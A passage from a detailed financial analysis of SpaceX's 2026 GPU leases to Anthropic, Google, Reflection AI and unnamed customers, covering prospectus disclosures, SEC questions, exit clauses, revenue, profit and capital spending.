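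(Some outlets date the post to the day before. FeedBagel's *Elon Musk's social media comments on SpaceX-Anthropic deal raise transparency concerns* has it late on Wednesday 27 May, so time zones probably explain the difference.)

Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* quotes Musk as calling the agreement "a short-term deal" on Monday 1 June. He said the companies might renew it at a lower, equal or higher price, or might let it end. He again said that SpaceX had asked for the short term, "as I thought we might need the compute back at some point".

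These posts caused some alarm because SpaceX was about to sell shares and its prospectus gave a price through May 2029. The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*, a Reuters report, noted that the filing did not mention a six-month lease. TechCrunch wrote that Musk had directly contradicted the filing. According to FeedBagel, sceptics worried that he had posted potentially important information on X that was missing from the 300-plus-page prospectus.

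The contradiction is mostly a matter of emphasis. The agreements would run until May 2029 unless a party ended them sooner, so they could truthfully be described by either their full term or the shorter period to which the parties were committed. The exit clause was public from the start, and Willison quoted it on his blog on the day of the filing.

Musk's critics had a point about the six months, though. In the 20 May version, SpaceX wrote only that either party could terminate on 90 days' notice. An investor would naturally have concluded that Anthropic could give notice at once and leave by August.

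### How SpaceX changed the wording

SpaceX corrected this on 1 June, when it filed an amended prospectus. It made three changes to the passage about Anthropic:

| | 20 May | 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| Size | No number of GPUs | About 325,000 Nvidia GPUs |
| Exit | 90 days' notice | 90 days' notice "after the initial three-month period" |
| What SpaceX was renting out | "unused compute capacity" | "a portion of the compute capacity" |

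The price, the reduced fees and the 2029 date stayed the same. The passage in SpaceX's next amendment, *S-1/A#2*, is identical to the 1 June version. The final prospectus of 12 June kept the price, the number of GPUs and the three-month period, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* by Cape Fear Advisors (2026), a newsletter that compares companies' filings.

The new exit clause almost exactly matches Musk's "180 day lease". If the three months ran from the signing on 3 May, either company could give notice from 3 August and leave on 1 November, 182 days after signing. Musk had mentioned the 180 days before SpaceX amended the prospectus, so the contract probably contained the three-month period from the start and SpaceX left it out of the first version of the prospectus.

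Taken literally, his "thereafter" would mean that neither side could give notice until the 180 days were over, making the minimum term nine months. The June prospectus supports a shorter minimum. He was also wrong to speak of renewing the lease, since by SpaceX's account it would continue at $1.25 billion a month until one side gave notice. The difference is small in practice, because a company that can leave in 90 days can also threaten to leave unless it gets a better price. Neither side could therefore count on the rent staying the same until 2029.

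Keeping the word "unused" would have been awkward. SpaceX was telling investors in the same document that computing power would decide who won in AI, and "unused" implied that a large amount of its own was going to waste. "A portion" avoids that problem but understates the amount, which was about half a gigawatt when SpaceX had only about one gigawatt installed at the end of March. SpaceX did still refer to a surplus. In another article, Cape Fear Advisors quotes it as saying that it would sell "excess capacity" to a limited number of customers.

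### How much of the $45 billion was certain

SpaceX could count on the rent only up to the earliest date on which Anthropic could leave. Under the June wording that was 1 November, so the guaranteed amount is:

July to October at the full rate: 4 × $1.25 billion = $5 billion

May and June at a reduced rate: less than 2 × $1.25 billion = $2.5 billion

total: between $5 billion and $7.5 billion

The table compares this reading of the contract with the others. Each range allows for a reduction in May and June of between almost nothing and almost the whole fee.

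| Reading | Earliest end | Rent until then |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May wording, with notice given on signing | 1 August 2026 | $1.25–3.75 billion |
| June wording, with notice given after three months | 1 November 2026 | $5–7.5 billion |
| Musk's post taken literally, with notice given after 180 days | 28 January 2027 | $8.6–11.1 billion |
| Nobody gives notice | 31 May 2029 | $43.75–46.25 billion |

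At most a sixth of the headline figure was therefore guaranteed. In July, Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* put the guaranteed amount even lower, at about $3.8 billion, but it left out the three-month period that SpaceX had added. The newsletter's later article includes that period.

The guaranteed minimum is too pessimistic as a forecast, of course, just as $45 billion is too optimistic. Gene Munster's estimate from early May, an 80% chance that the deal would last two years, gives a figure in between. Two years of rent come to at least $27.5 billion. If there was an 80% chance of that and a 20% chance of only the minimum, SpaceX could expect at least:

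0.8 × 27.5 + 0.2 × 5 = $23 billion

Munster gave his odds before anyone outside the two companies knew about the exit clause, and he might have lowered them afterwards. Still, a reasonable investor in June could have valued the contract at about half the headline figure, with a very wide margin of error.

### The regulator's question

On 29 May, the day after Musk's post about the 180 days, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked SpaceX about the contract. The SEC reviews every prospectus of this kind, but its letters to SpaceX were unusually long. The first contained 56 comments, compared with an average of 22 in a recent sample of 50 share sales, according to *Post-mortem* (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026).

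The SEC's staff asked SpaceX "what consideration you gave to filing this agreement", meaning publishing the contract itself as an attachment to the prospectus. Musk's post may have prompted the question, but the staff had raised the subject before. Their letter refers to the price as one of the revisions SpaceX made after an earlier comment, so SpaceX may have disclosed the price only because of the SEC.

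US rules require a company to publish its important contracts when it sells shares. Contracts that it signs in the ordinary course of business are exempt, with a few exceptions. One exception covers any contract on which the company's business is "substantially dependent". SpaceX's lawyers replied on 1 June that renting out computing power was part of its ordinary business and that it did not depend on Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors quotes their two reasons:

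- If the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because of the shortage, or SpaceX could use it for its own models.
- Either side could leave on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences", which SpaceX called "inconsistent with the substantial dependence requirement".

The lawyers added that this flexibility was "a reason why the Company negotiated for a termination provision".

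SpaceX was probably right that it could find new customers while GPUs were so scarce. Four days after the letter, Google agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX. But the letter did not mention what SpaceX could charge new customers. At spring market rates, the GPUs that Anthropic was renting would have brought in about $9.8 billion a year, a third less than Anthropic was paying. Finding new customers "easily" also depended on the shortage continuing.

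Using the capacity for Grok was a weaker alternative. xAI had struggled to make Colossus 1 part of a larger training system, and Grok had too few users to fill it with inference. Only the GPUs at Colossus 2, about a third of the total, would have been easy to return to training.

The argument from the exit clause is the least convincing. A short notice period means the income is insecure, but a company can still depend heavily on insecure income. A shop that gets most of its sales from one customer is in more danger if that customer can leave at any time.

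SpaceX's dependence on the contract is also debatable. The company as a whole made an operating loss of $1.94 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Three months of Anthropic's rent at the full rate, $3.75 billion, would have turned that into a profit of around $1.5 billion after running costs. Cape Fear Advisors objected that SpaceX could not both use the contract to help sell its shares and treat it as too ordinary to publish.

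On the other hand, SpaceX would have survived without Anthropic. Starlink and SpaceX's other connectivity services brought in $11.4 billion in 2025 and made a healthy profit. SpaceX held almost $16 billion in cash at the end of March and expected the share sale to raise about $74 billion, equal to nearly five years of the rent. SpaceX had the better case if "substantially dependent" means that the business could not carry on without the contract, but the SEC had good reason to ask if it means that the contract determines whether the company makes a profit or a loss.

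SpaceX did not publish the agreements, so outsiders had only its summary. They couldn't check whether Musk really had a right to take the GPUs back if Claude "harmed humanity", how large the discount was in May and June, or what would happen if SpaceX delivered the capacity late. SpaceX's shares began trading on 12 June, eleven days after the letter, but people who bought them that day could not read it because the SEC did not release the correspondence until 13 July.

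### Why the lease was so short

The short lease left SpaceX with less secure income to show investors. CoreWeave can present its long, binding contracts to lenders and shareholders as secure income. A firm commitment through 2029 would have given SpaceX about $45 billion of such income just before it went to investors. If Musk is right that SpaceX asked for the short term, the company must have wanted something else more than that income.

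Musk's own explanation is that SpaceX might need the GPUs for its own models. The prospectus offers some support for this. In it, SpaceX said that it planned larger models and might take capacity back, and warned investors that it needed many more AI chips than it could currently get. A lab in that position would be unwise to rent out half its computing power for three years without a way to recover it.

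A wish to return to training doesn't explain why Anthropic could also end the lease. SpaceX needed only its own right to end it to get the GPUs back. Letting Anthropic leave too gave up the guaranteed income without giving SpaceX any more access to its GPUs. Musk was also looking for more tenants in the same week that he talked about taking the compute back. He could do both if SpaceX built quickly and kept every lease short, but his search for tenants suggests he didn't expect to run out of GPUs soon.

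The other possibility is that one or both companies wanted to avoid a long commitment, whatever happened to Grok. The rent for an H100 had risen by almost 40% in five months, so SpaceX had good commercial reason to prefer a short lease if it expected rents to keep rising. Musk's remark about renewing at "a higher price" fits this motive. He was also still calling Anthropic evil in February, and may not have wanted to tie himself to it for three years. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Is Already Preparing to Evict Anthropic From SpaceX's Data Center* suggested that he might want the lease to show investors that SpaceX could rent out computing power. Six months would be long enough to show that.

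Anthropic also had reasons not to commit to paying $1.25 billion a month until 2029. It was paying well above the market rate and had far more capacity on order elsewhere. Cape Fear Advisors argued that once those data centres opened, Anthropic would use the computing power it already owned or had paid for and drop the expensive rental first. So even if SpaceX asked for the short term, Anthropic probably didn't need much persuading. Neither company responded to reporters' questions about Musk's account, and the only other evidence for it is the lawyers' statement that SpaceX had negotiated for the exit clause. That statement deserves some weight because SpaceX made it to a regulator, but it also helped SpaceX keep the contract private.

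A general wish for flexibility therefore explains the terms better than a plan to return to training does. It accounts for both sides' right to exit, the talk of a new price and the search for other customers, though Musk may still have worried about Grok's future needs. The October amendments also support this explanation, because they prevented either company from giving notice before 2027. SpaceX would have been unlikely to accept that if it had urgently wanted the GPUs back.

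## June to December 2026: new customers and a larger Anthropic contract

On 5 June 2026, SpaceX disclosed that Google would rent 110,000 GPUs. Four days earlier, SpaceX's lawyers had assured the SEC that the company could easily find other tenants. By the end of October, SpaceX had also signed the start-up Reflection AI, reported two large contracts with unnamed customers, and expanded Anthropic's lease, raising the rent to about two and a half times the June level.

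### Google

Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, or about $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). The fee also covers conventional processors, memory and related equipment. Google called the rented computing power bridge capacity to meet surging demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for businesses, according to The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute*.

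The GPUs are almost certainly at Colossus 2. Anthropic had already rented all of Colossus 1, and SpaceX (2026) told analysts on 4 August that its second-quarter rental contracts covered only the two Colossus sites.

Google pays far more for each GPU than Anthropic did under the June terms:

$920 million × 12 ÷ (110,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours) = $11.46 per GPU-hour

Anthropic's rate was $5.27. Most of its GPUs were older ones at Colossus 1, which partly explains why it paid less than Google. But a Blackwell B200 cost only $4.95 an hour on the spot market in late April, so Google probably paid a large premium for getting so many chips at once. Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, told analysts that the economics were "increasingly favorable" with each new agreement.

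SpaceX had to deliver the GPUs by 30 September. If it was late, Google could end the contract after a one-month grace period or keep whatever was ready at a proportionally lower fee, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Either side can also give 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026. Google could therefore leave at the end of March 2027 after paying the full fee for only six months. That comes to $5.5 billion, or 18% of the headline total, plus reduced fees for the ramp-up from June to September.

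SpaceX seems to have met the deadline. Press reports in late October and early December gave Google's payment as the full $920 million a month, although the reporters may simply have repeated the contract price.

Google and Anthropic together would pay about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's revenue in 2025, as Fortune (2026) pointed out in July.

### Reflection AI

Reflection AI, a start-up barely two years old that develops open-source models, is a much smaller tenant. It agreed to pay $150 million a month from 1 July 2026 through 2029, or $6.3 billion in total, for Nvidia GB300 systems at Colossus 2. At Google's price per GPU, the monthly payment would rent about 18,000 GPUs. Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* that either side could give 90 days' notice after the first three months, so Reflection could leave as early as the end of December 2026, after paying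 $900 million.

Nvidia invested around $800 million in Reflection in 2025, enough to cover just over five months of the rent. Nvidia therefore sells chips to SpaceX and also finances a company that rents them. Reflection's demand for GPUs can still be real, but it probably relies more on investors than on sales to pay for them.

Under these contracts, SpaceX was leasing out about 233,000 GPUs at Colossus 2: 105,000 to Anthropic, 110,000 to Google and perhaps 18,000 to Reflection. That is slightly more than Colossus 1 contains. xAI could easily spare Colossus 1 because it was an awkward older site, but that reason doesn't apply to newer GPUs in the complex where xAI trained Grok.

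SpaceX was also expanding its total computing capacity quickly, from 1 gigawatt at the end of March to 1.4 gigawatts at the end of June. If 480 of the newer GPUs together use about a megawatt, the three tenants needed just under half of Colossus 2, so xAI still had a large amount of computing power for Grok.

### Two contracts without a named customer

On the August call, Johnsen said that SpaceX had signed up another $6.7 billion of rental revenue in the first few weeks of July. The revenue covers six months, an average of about $1.12 billion a month, and starts to ramp up in October. He did not name any customer or the hardware, or say whether the money came from one contract or several.

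Johnsen announced another deal at a Goldman Sachs conference on 10 September, again without naming the customer. It brings in $1.11 billion a month from 1 December, or about $13.3 billion a year, according to The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026). At Google's price per GPU, that would rent about 133,000 GPUs.

The site, length and exit clause of the September contract are not public either. SpaceX said in its third-quarter report that its cloud contracts typically last three years and let either side leave on 90 days' notice, so this one probably has similar terms.

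### The $41.1 billion total

After the conference, reports put SpaceX's rental income at $41.1 billion a year. ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI заполучила загадочного заказчика, который будет приносить ей $13,3 млрд в год* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, attributes the figure to Johnsen, citing the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics. Basenor's *SpaceX Lands $13.3B/Year AI Compute Deal Starting December 2026* (2026) links it instead to a post by Sawyer Merritt, a commentator on Musk's companies, so it is unclear whether Johnsen gave the total himself.

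The known fees do add up to it. In billions of dollars a year, for Anthropic, Google, Reflection and the September customer:

15 + 11.04 + 1.8 + 13.3 = 41.14

ServerNews wrongly reported that annual rental income had already reached this level. In September, Google was still in its ramp-up period and the newest contract had not started. The sum was a forecast for December, and it left out the $6.7 billion from July. It also used Anthropic's June rent, which was soon out of date.

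### Talks with Microsoft and Musk's change of attitude

SpaceX's AI unit also held talks over the summer about leasing computing capacity to Microsoft, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*. Neither company has announced a lease. ServerNews also mentions rumours of talks with the Pentagon in July over a contract that could be worth billions of dollars.

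SpaceX could have signed with Microsoft without disclosing it. Between its prospectus and the end of October, SpaceX filed ten current reports, which are notices of important events. Cape Fear Advisors found that only one, on the purchase of Cursor, used the heading for major new contracts. SpaceX did not use that heading even for the September contract, which was worth $13.3 billion a year.

The Information described the Microsoft talks as a sign of how fully Musk had embraced the neocloud business after his "initial reluctance". That reluctance can't have lasted long, since he was already looking for more tenants in May. He may have disliked long commitments more than renting out computing power.

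By August Musk was much more comfortable with the idea. When a UBS analyst asked how much of its new capacity SpaceX would have to reserve for Grok, he replied that training Grok would take a shrinking share, "maybe 10%", and that far more would go to inference or to outside customers.

High rents are the obvious reason for the change. Musk guessed that each watt of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, would bring in $30 to $50, presumably per year, compared with the $10 to $12 that neoclouds usually earn. He also argued that prices would keep rising, because the supply of memory chips was growing by about 20% a year and demand by 200% or more. He had an interest in saying this, but Google's contract suggests that customers were already paying prices in the range he gave for Rubin. If its GPUs are GB300s, Google pays about $48 a year for each watt.

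### Anthropic's amended terms

Anthropic published its side of the arrangement on 26 October, when it filed to sell its own shares. It had signed and amended several agreements with SpaceX between May and October. Cape Fear Advisors compared them with the terms in SpaceX's June prospectus:

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full delivery | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
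| Maximum total | $43.75–46.25 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End of term | May 2029 | In 2029, month not given |
| Either side can first give notice | August 2026 | January 2027 for some of the capacity, March 2027 for the rest |
| Earliest exit | Early November 2026 | Early April and late May 2027 |

Anthropic expected SpaceX to deliver all the capacity in December. The notice period is still 90 days.

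SpaceX's quarterly reports show how the payments grew, but they refer to its largest customer only as "Customer B". *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 29 October Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, identified this customer as Anthropic. Anthropic declined to comment and SpaceX did not respond, but the figures are consistent with Bloomberg's report.

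Customer B supplied about $1.5 billion, or 19.5%, of SpaceX's $7.8 billion in second-quarter revenue. At the full rate, Anthropic would have paid $2.5 billion for May and June. If SpaceX recorded the revenue as Anthropic paid it, the undisclosed discount for those months was about 40%.

Customer B paid $5.03 billion in the third quarter, more than the $3.75 billion due under the June terms, so Anthropic must have begun renting extra capacity before October.

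The new maximum total also suggests a later end date. If Anthropic pays between $1.7 billion and $3.1 billion a month in October and November and $3.1 billion a month from December, its payments will total $120.5 billion around November 2029. Cape Fear Advisors, working only from the contract terms, calculated a range from late July to early December. Alternatively, the contracts may still end in May 2029, before Anthropic has spent the full amount.

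Much of the $120.5 billion remains uncertain. By the end of November, Anthropic would have paid between $10 billion and $13 billion. Another four months at $3.1 billion a month would take the payments to early April, and the agreement with the later exit date could add as much as $6 billion by the end of May. SpaceX can therefore count on roughly $22 billion to $31 billion. That is about four times the amount guaranteed in June, but only a fifth to a quarter of the $120.5 billion.

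### Who the unnamed customers might be

Anthropic's monthly fee rose by $1.85 billion between the June and October terms. One of SpaceX's two unnamed contracts could account for part of that increase, though this is a guess.

The dates fit in both cases. The September contract starts on 1 December, and Anthropic expected full delivery that month. The July contract covers six months from October, which would take it to the end of March 2027, when one of Anthropic's commitments ends. But Anthropic can't be behind both unless its original rent fell, because the three fees together would exceed the $3.1 billion it disclosed:

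1.25 + 1.12 + 1.11 = $3.48 billion a month

Microsoft could also be the customer for the September contract, since SpaceX signed the contract just after the summer talks, though this is also a guess. The News International's headline refers to a "fourth billion-dollar AI customer", but if the September customer is Anthropic, SpaceX had only three.

The answer affects both the total rent and how much of it comes from Anthropic. These are the annual figures once every tenant pays in full, without the July contract:

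| Assumption | Total rent | Anthropic's share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on its June terms (the $41.1 billion total) | $41.1 billion | 36% |
| Amended terms, September customer is Anthropic | $50.0 billion | 74% |
| Amended terms, September customer is someone else | $63.4 billion | 59% |

### Who needed whom

Anthropic needed the GPUs badly enough to give up much of its freedom to leave. In May, it could expect to use Colossus only until cheaper capacity arrived elsewhere. Although Amazon was due to provide nearly a gigawatt by the end of 2026, Anthropic more than doubled its spending with SpaceX and committed itself into 2027.

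Anthropic probably also paid more for each additional GPU. At the June price, another $1.85 billion a month would rent about 480,000 GPUs, which need roughly a gigawatt. SpaceX expected its capacity to grow from 1.4 gigawatts at the end of June to just over 2 gigawatts by the end of the year, and it had promised some of that to Google. At Google's price, the same money would rent about 220,000 GPUs, which need slightly under half a gigawatt, and SpaceX could supply that much more easily. If the price stayed at the June level, SpaceX must have taken many GPUs away from Grok.

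Musk said he had wanted a short lease so that SpaceX could take the GPUs back in a shortage. The shortage continued, and he expected to release Grok 5 before the end of the year. But SpaceX rented Anthropic more GPUs and gave up its right to end the lease at short notice before 2027, evidently because the rent was worth more to it than the computing power.

Anthropic had another reason to want a firmer commitment, because investors considering its shares would have worried that Musk could cut off a large part of its computing power within three months. The new terms protected Anthropic through its share sale and for several months after. SpaceX had held its own share sale in June with much less certainty about its largest tenant.

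Each company therefore depended more on the other in October than in June. Anthropic's need was more urgent, which is why it accepted such a large bill. SpaceX may lose this bargaining advantage in early 2027, when Anthropic's commitments end and its orders from Google and Broadcom begin to arrive. Anthropic will then be in a much better position to demand a lower price.

The amendments also weaken SpaceX's argument to the SEC that the 90-day exit clause kept it from depending on Anthropic. The first date for giving notice is now at least five months later than it was in June, and Anthropic now provides over a third of SpaceX's revenue. Cape Fear Advisors found that no SpaceX filing since the prospectus had named Anthropic, so SpaceX's shareholders have to look up the terms in Anthropic's filing.

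### The risk of relying on a few tenants

*SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the AI segment's third-quarter revenue was $7.6 billion. Customer B's $5.03 billion was about two-thirds of that and 34.5% of the whole company's revenue, which made Anthropic a bigger customer than the US government. From December, Anthropic and Google together should pay at least three-quarters of the rent from the contracts in the table, and 96% if Anthropic is the September customer.

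All the named tenants can leave by the middle of 2027:

| Tenant | Monthly fee from December | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI | $0.15 billion | End of December 2026 |
| Google | $0.92 billion | End of March 2027 |
| Anthropic | About $3.1 billion | Early April and late May 2027 |

SpaceX's own figures reflect this uncertainty. It reported a backlog (signed orders it had yet to fulfil) of $47.5 billion at the end of June for the entire company, including rockets and Starlink. By then, the contracts with Anthropic, Google and Reflection had a combined headline value of about $82 billion, so SpaceX evidently counted only part of that as firm orders.

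No tenant is known to have given notice by early December, and demand still looked strong. On 28 November, Musk said that Google was interested in renting more computing capacity, but he gave no details (The Express Tribune, *Musk says Google is interested in renting more computing capacity from SpaceX*, 2026). His statement, the unnamed contracts and the Microsoft talks support the lawyers' claim that SpaceX could find new tenants quickly. Google's price suggests that replacements might even pay more for the newer GPUs.

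However, Google and Anthropic rent from SpaceX because they don't yet have enough capacity of their own. They are most likely to leave if the shortage of computing power ends. Both will then want to leave or pay less, and SpaceX will be looking for replacements when other companies have GPUs to spare. A slump in demand for AI would have the same effect. Anthropic's new rent is $37 billion a year, more than its annualised revenue in April, so its ability to pay depends on continued growth.

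Musk argues that SpaceX is safer than other neoclouds because it also earns money from Starlink and rocket launches. SpaceX had $100 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June, after its share sale and a large bond issue.

But SpaceX is also spending far more than most neoclouds could. It put $15.8 billion into AI computing in the second quarter and plans to spend more than $74 billion on new facilities in Texas and Arizona, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Google eyes more SpaceX computing capacity, Musk says*. SpaceX will need tenants for those sites for years, but the named tenants have committed only for months.

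## August to December 2026: whether the rentals brought profit

SpaceX's AI segment made its first operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, which was also the first quarter in which Anthropic paid the full rent throughout. The profit was $431 million on revenue of $7.56 billion. Over the first nine months of the year, the segment still lost $3.3 billion, and it spent $40 billion on new equipment and buildings. In millions of dollars:

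| | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising on X | 343 | 367 | 538 | 1,248 |
| All other revenue, including rent | 475 | 2,194 | 7,022 | 9,691 |
| Total revenue | 818 | 2,561 | 7,560 | 10,939 |
| Operating costs | 3,287 | 3,818 | 7,129 | 14,234 |
| Operating income | −2,469 | −1,257 | 431 | −3,295 |
| Capital expenditure | 7,723 | 15,828 | 16,444 | 39,995 |

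The third-quarter profit is consistent with the results for the whole company. SpaceX's operating income was $2.79 billion, as Gerut reported, and $2.37 billion of it came from Starlink and other connectivity services. That leaves about $0.42 billion for AI and rockets together, so the rocket business must have roughly broken even.

Many headlines used a larger number, SpaceX's net income of $4.4 billion. SatNews' *SpaceX Returns to Profitability With $4.4 Billion Third Quarter* (2026) credited the profit to growth in Starlink and computing. But net income was $1.6 billion higher than operating income, so at least that much came from outside the company's operations.

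The AI segment's results improved in two stages. In the first, between the first and second quarters, its revenue rose by $1,743 million and its operating costs by only $531 million. Almost all of the extra cost was depreciation (up $392 million) and share-based pay (up $138 million). Other costs hardly changed in total, as expected if the first tenant mostly took over GPUs that xAI had already bought and installed. Bret Johnsen told analysts on SpaceX's August call that the new deals had high margins because the company was earning money from "available compute capacity".

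In the third quarter, revenue rose by another $5.0 billion, but costs rose by $3.3 billion, so only about a third of the extra revenue became operating profit, compared with 70% in the second quarter. By then SpaceX was also paying for newly built capacity and for the staff and computing of Cursor, which it had just bought.

### How much of the revenue was rent

SpaceX does not report its rental income separately but combines it with revenue from Grok, X subscriptions, data licensing and, since the third quarter, Cursor. For the second quarter, however, SpaceX (2026) disclosed that new cloud agreements brought in $1.6 billion. That leaves about $0.6 billion for everything else in the category, roughly 25% more than in the first quarter.

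SpaceX also has to disclose how much of its revenue comes from any customer that supplies more than a tenth of it. "Customer B", reportedly Anthropic, paid $1.52 billion in the second quarter, about 95% of the new rental income, and $5.03 billion in the third. For the third quarter, the contracts and the earlier results allow an estimate of where the segment's revenue came from:

| Source of third-quarter revenue | $ billion |
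|---|---|
| Customer B | 5.03 |
| Reflection AI, at its contract price | 0.45 |
| Grok, X subscriptions and data licensing, if unchanged since the second quarter | 0.60 |
| Cursor and Google's reduced early fees (the remainder) | 0.94 |
| Advertising on X | 0.54 |
| Total | 7.56 |

Total rent was therefore between about $5.5 billion and $6.4 billion, or 38% to 44% of SpaceX's revenue. The lower figure applies if Google had paid almost nothing yet, and the higher one if Cursor contributed almost nothing.

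Renting supplied less than half of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, although some press reports have credited it with more than half. The whole AI segment supplied 52%, or 48% without advertising, and that 48% still includes Grok, X subscriptions and Cursor. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) notes that SpaceX listed greater adoption of Grok among the reasons for the growth, along with the cloud agreements and Cursor. If Grok's revenue did grow, the rent was probably below the top of the range.

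The claim may have become true in December. SpaceX expected its revenue that month to reach an annual rate of at least $100 billion, and its known contracts, not counting the one from July, should bring in $50 billion to $63 billion a year from then on.

Little of this income is secure. In its results, SpaceX reported $14.1 billion in "contracted sales" from the second quarter's cloud agreements, counting only the period in which neither side can cancel. That is close to the contracts' combined minimum payments and about a sixth of their headline value.

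### Making a profit while spending twice the revenue

The AI segment's capital expenditure in the third quarter was 2.2 times its revenue. It could still report a profit because depreciation spreads that spending over many years. Suppose that 70% of the $16.44 billion went on computing equipment with a life of 5.5 years, and the rest on buildings, power and cooling with a life of 20 years. The yearly depreciation is then:

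equipment: 16.44 × 0.7 ÷ 5.5 = $2.09 billion

everything else: 16.44 × 0.3 ÷ 20 = $0.25 billion

total: $2.34 billion a year, or about $0.6 billion a quarter

Depreciation also starts only when equipment is ready for use. Most of the equipment SpaceX bought in the third quarter was probably not yet running, so it hardly affected that quarter's profit.

By the same method, the $40 billion that SpaceX spent on AI in nine months will add about $1.4 billion to the segment's quarterly costs once everything it paid for is in use. The new rent should easily cover this as long as the tenants stay. Anthropic's payments alone are due to rise from an average of $1.7 billion a month in the third quarter to $3.1 billion in December. At the December rate, they would bring in about $4.3 billion more per quarter than in the third quarter.

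The cash figures look much worse than the profit. In the second quarter, the AI segment had adjusted EBITDA of $1.15 billion but spent $15.83 billion on new assets, a shortfall of almost $15 billion. *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises* compared SpaceX to a young start-up because the whole company had used $16 billion of cash that quarter, twice its revenue. SpaceX could afford this because it had just raised $85.7 billion from its share sale and $25 billion from bonds.

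Johnsen defended the spending by telling analysts that new computing equipment was paying for itself in less than a year. He said that it was almost like a cost of goods sold, meaning something a company buys and quickly resells. Google's contract supports him if its GPUs are Nvidia's GB300s. Google would then be paying about $48 a year per watt for capacity that costs SpaceX about $43 per watt to build:

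43 ÷ 48 = 0.9 years, or about 11 months

This leaves out electricity, staff and interest. Anthropic's original terms were less generous, and repaying the cost under them would have taken about 17 months. In both cases, the tenant can leave before SpaceX has its money back. Johnsen's claim is therefore plausible for the newest contracts, but it depends on tenants staying longer than they have to, or on others replacing them at a similar price.

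Two other costs could turn the third-quarter profit of $431 million into a loss. One is that the chips may age faster than assumed. The AI segment recorded $1,885 million of depreciation in the second quarter. If three-quarters of that was for chips, and they last four years instead of 5.5, true depreciation was about $530 million higher, which is more than the third-quarter profit.

The other is interest. SpaceX paid $629 million of interest in the second quarter and does not divide it among its segments. AI accounted for 86% of the company's capital expenditure that quarter. If it also accounted for 70% of the interest, its share would be $440 million a quarter, slightly more than the third-quarter profit. (SpaceX also earned $340 million of interest on its cash, but most of that cash came from selling shares.)

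### How investors and analysts reacted

Investors were unimpressed by SpaceX's first results, although the results were better than expected. The shares had already fallen below their June sale price of $135. They rose 9.4% to $125.33 on 4 August, just before SpaceX reported, then dropped by more than 8% in after-hours trading, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* put the fall at 11%, and Barchart put it at 12%. Based on the 13.6 billion shares listed in SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the third quarter, a 12% fall would reduce the company's market value by about $200 billion, or 13 times the yearly rent Anthropic agreed to in May.

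Revenue had beaten the average forecast by nearly $0.9 billion, and the net loss was less than half what analysts had expected, but spending was higher than expected. Fortune (2026) wrote that investors would probably ask how long the spending would take to produce revenue. It also noted that insiders would soon be free to sell shares. About 900 million more shares were due to become available after the third-quarter results, compared with 639 million in the original sale. Some of the fall may therefore have had little to do with AI.

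Ten days later, *SpaceX postQ*, a note for S&P Global (Patra and Kapadia, 2026), reported that analysts had sharply raised their forecasts of SpaceX's earnings and also expected significantly higher capital expenditure. These revisions are consistent, since SpaceX has to buy GPUs for each new tenant before it can rent them out.

The third-quarter results also beat the forecasts. Analysts had expected the AI segment to bring in $6.47 billion, and it brought in $1.09 billion more. This accounted for over 60% of the company's revenue above forecast. The company's operating income was $2.79 billion, against a forecast of $2.33 billion.

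But Johnsen then said he expected SpaceX's capital expenditure to reach $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter, according to *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026). In August he had told analysts to expect spending in each of the next two quarters to be about the same as the second quarter's $18.4 billion. Third-quarter spending was close to that, at $19.6 billion, but the new forecast for the fourth quarter is about twice as high. It would bring the total for 2026 to between $83 billion and $88 billion.

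Even before this announcement, analysts had expected spending to grow for years. Melissa Otto, head of Visible Alpha research at S&P Global, cited forecasts of about $70 billion for 2026 and $197.4 billion for 2028. Analysts expected SpaceX's debt to reach $350 billion in 2029. Interest on that debt would be about $20 billion a year at 5.855%, the average rate on the bonds SpaceX sold in June. The whole company's annualized operating income was $11 billion in the third quarter, so it would have to roughly double just to pay the interest. That could be very difficult if a few tenants left, which they could do at 90 days' notice.

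Craig Moffett, of the research firm MoffettNathanson, argued in an interview with Ben Thompson published on 22 October that the AI investment boom can pay off only if businesses outside the technology industry buy AI products and services. SpaceX's rental income is not evidence that they are doing so, because its known tenants are all AI developers. EconoTimes pointed out that SpaceX does not disclose its cloud customers' industries or how much of the segment's revenue comes from outside technology.

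Moffett's argument applies less to Anthropic, which already has many business customers, than to Reflection, which depends more on its investors. But many buyers of Anthropic's programming tools work in technology. Google could pay its rent from its other businesses even if its AI products disappointed.

The research firm Gartner estimated that data-centre owners will need $8.5 trillion through 2030, but that AI-linked revenue will be at most $3.6 trillion. It also expected more than 80% of neoclouds to lose their independence by 2030. A shortfall of this size would hurt SpaceX even if it outlasted its competitors, because its tenants would have less to spend on rent.

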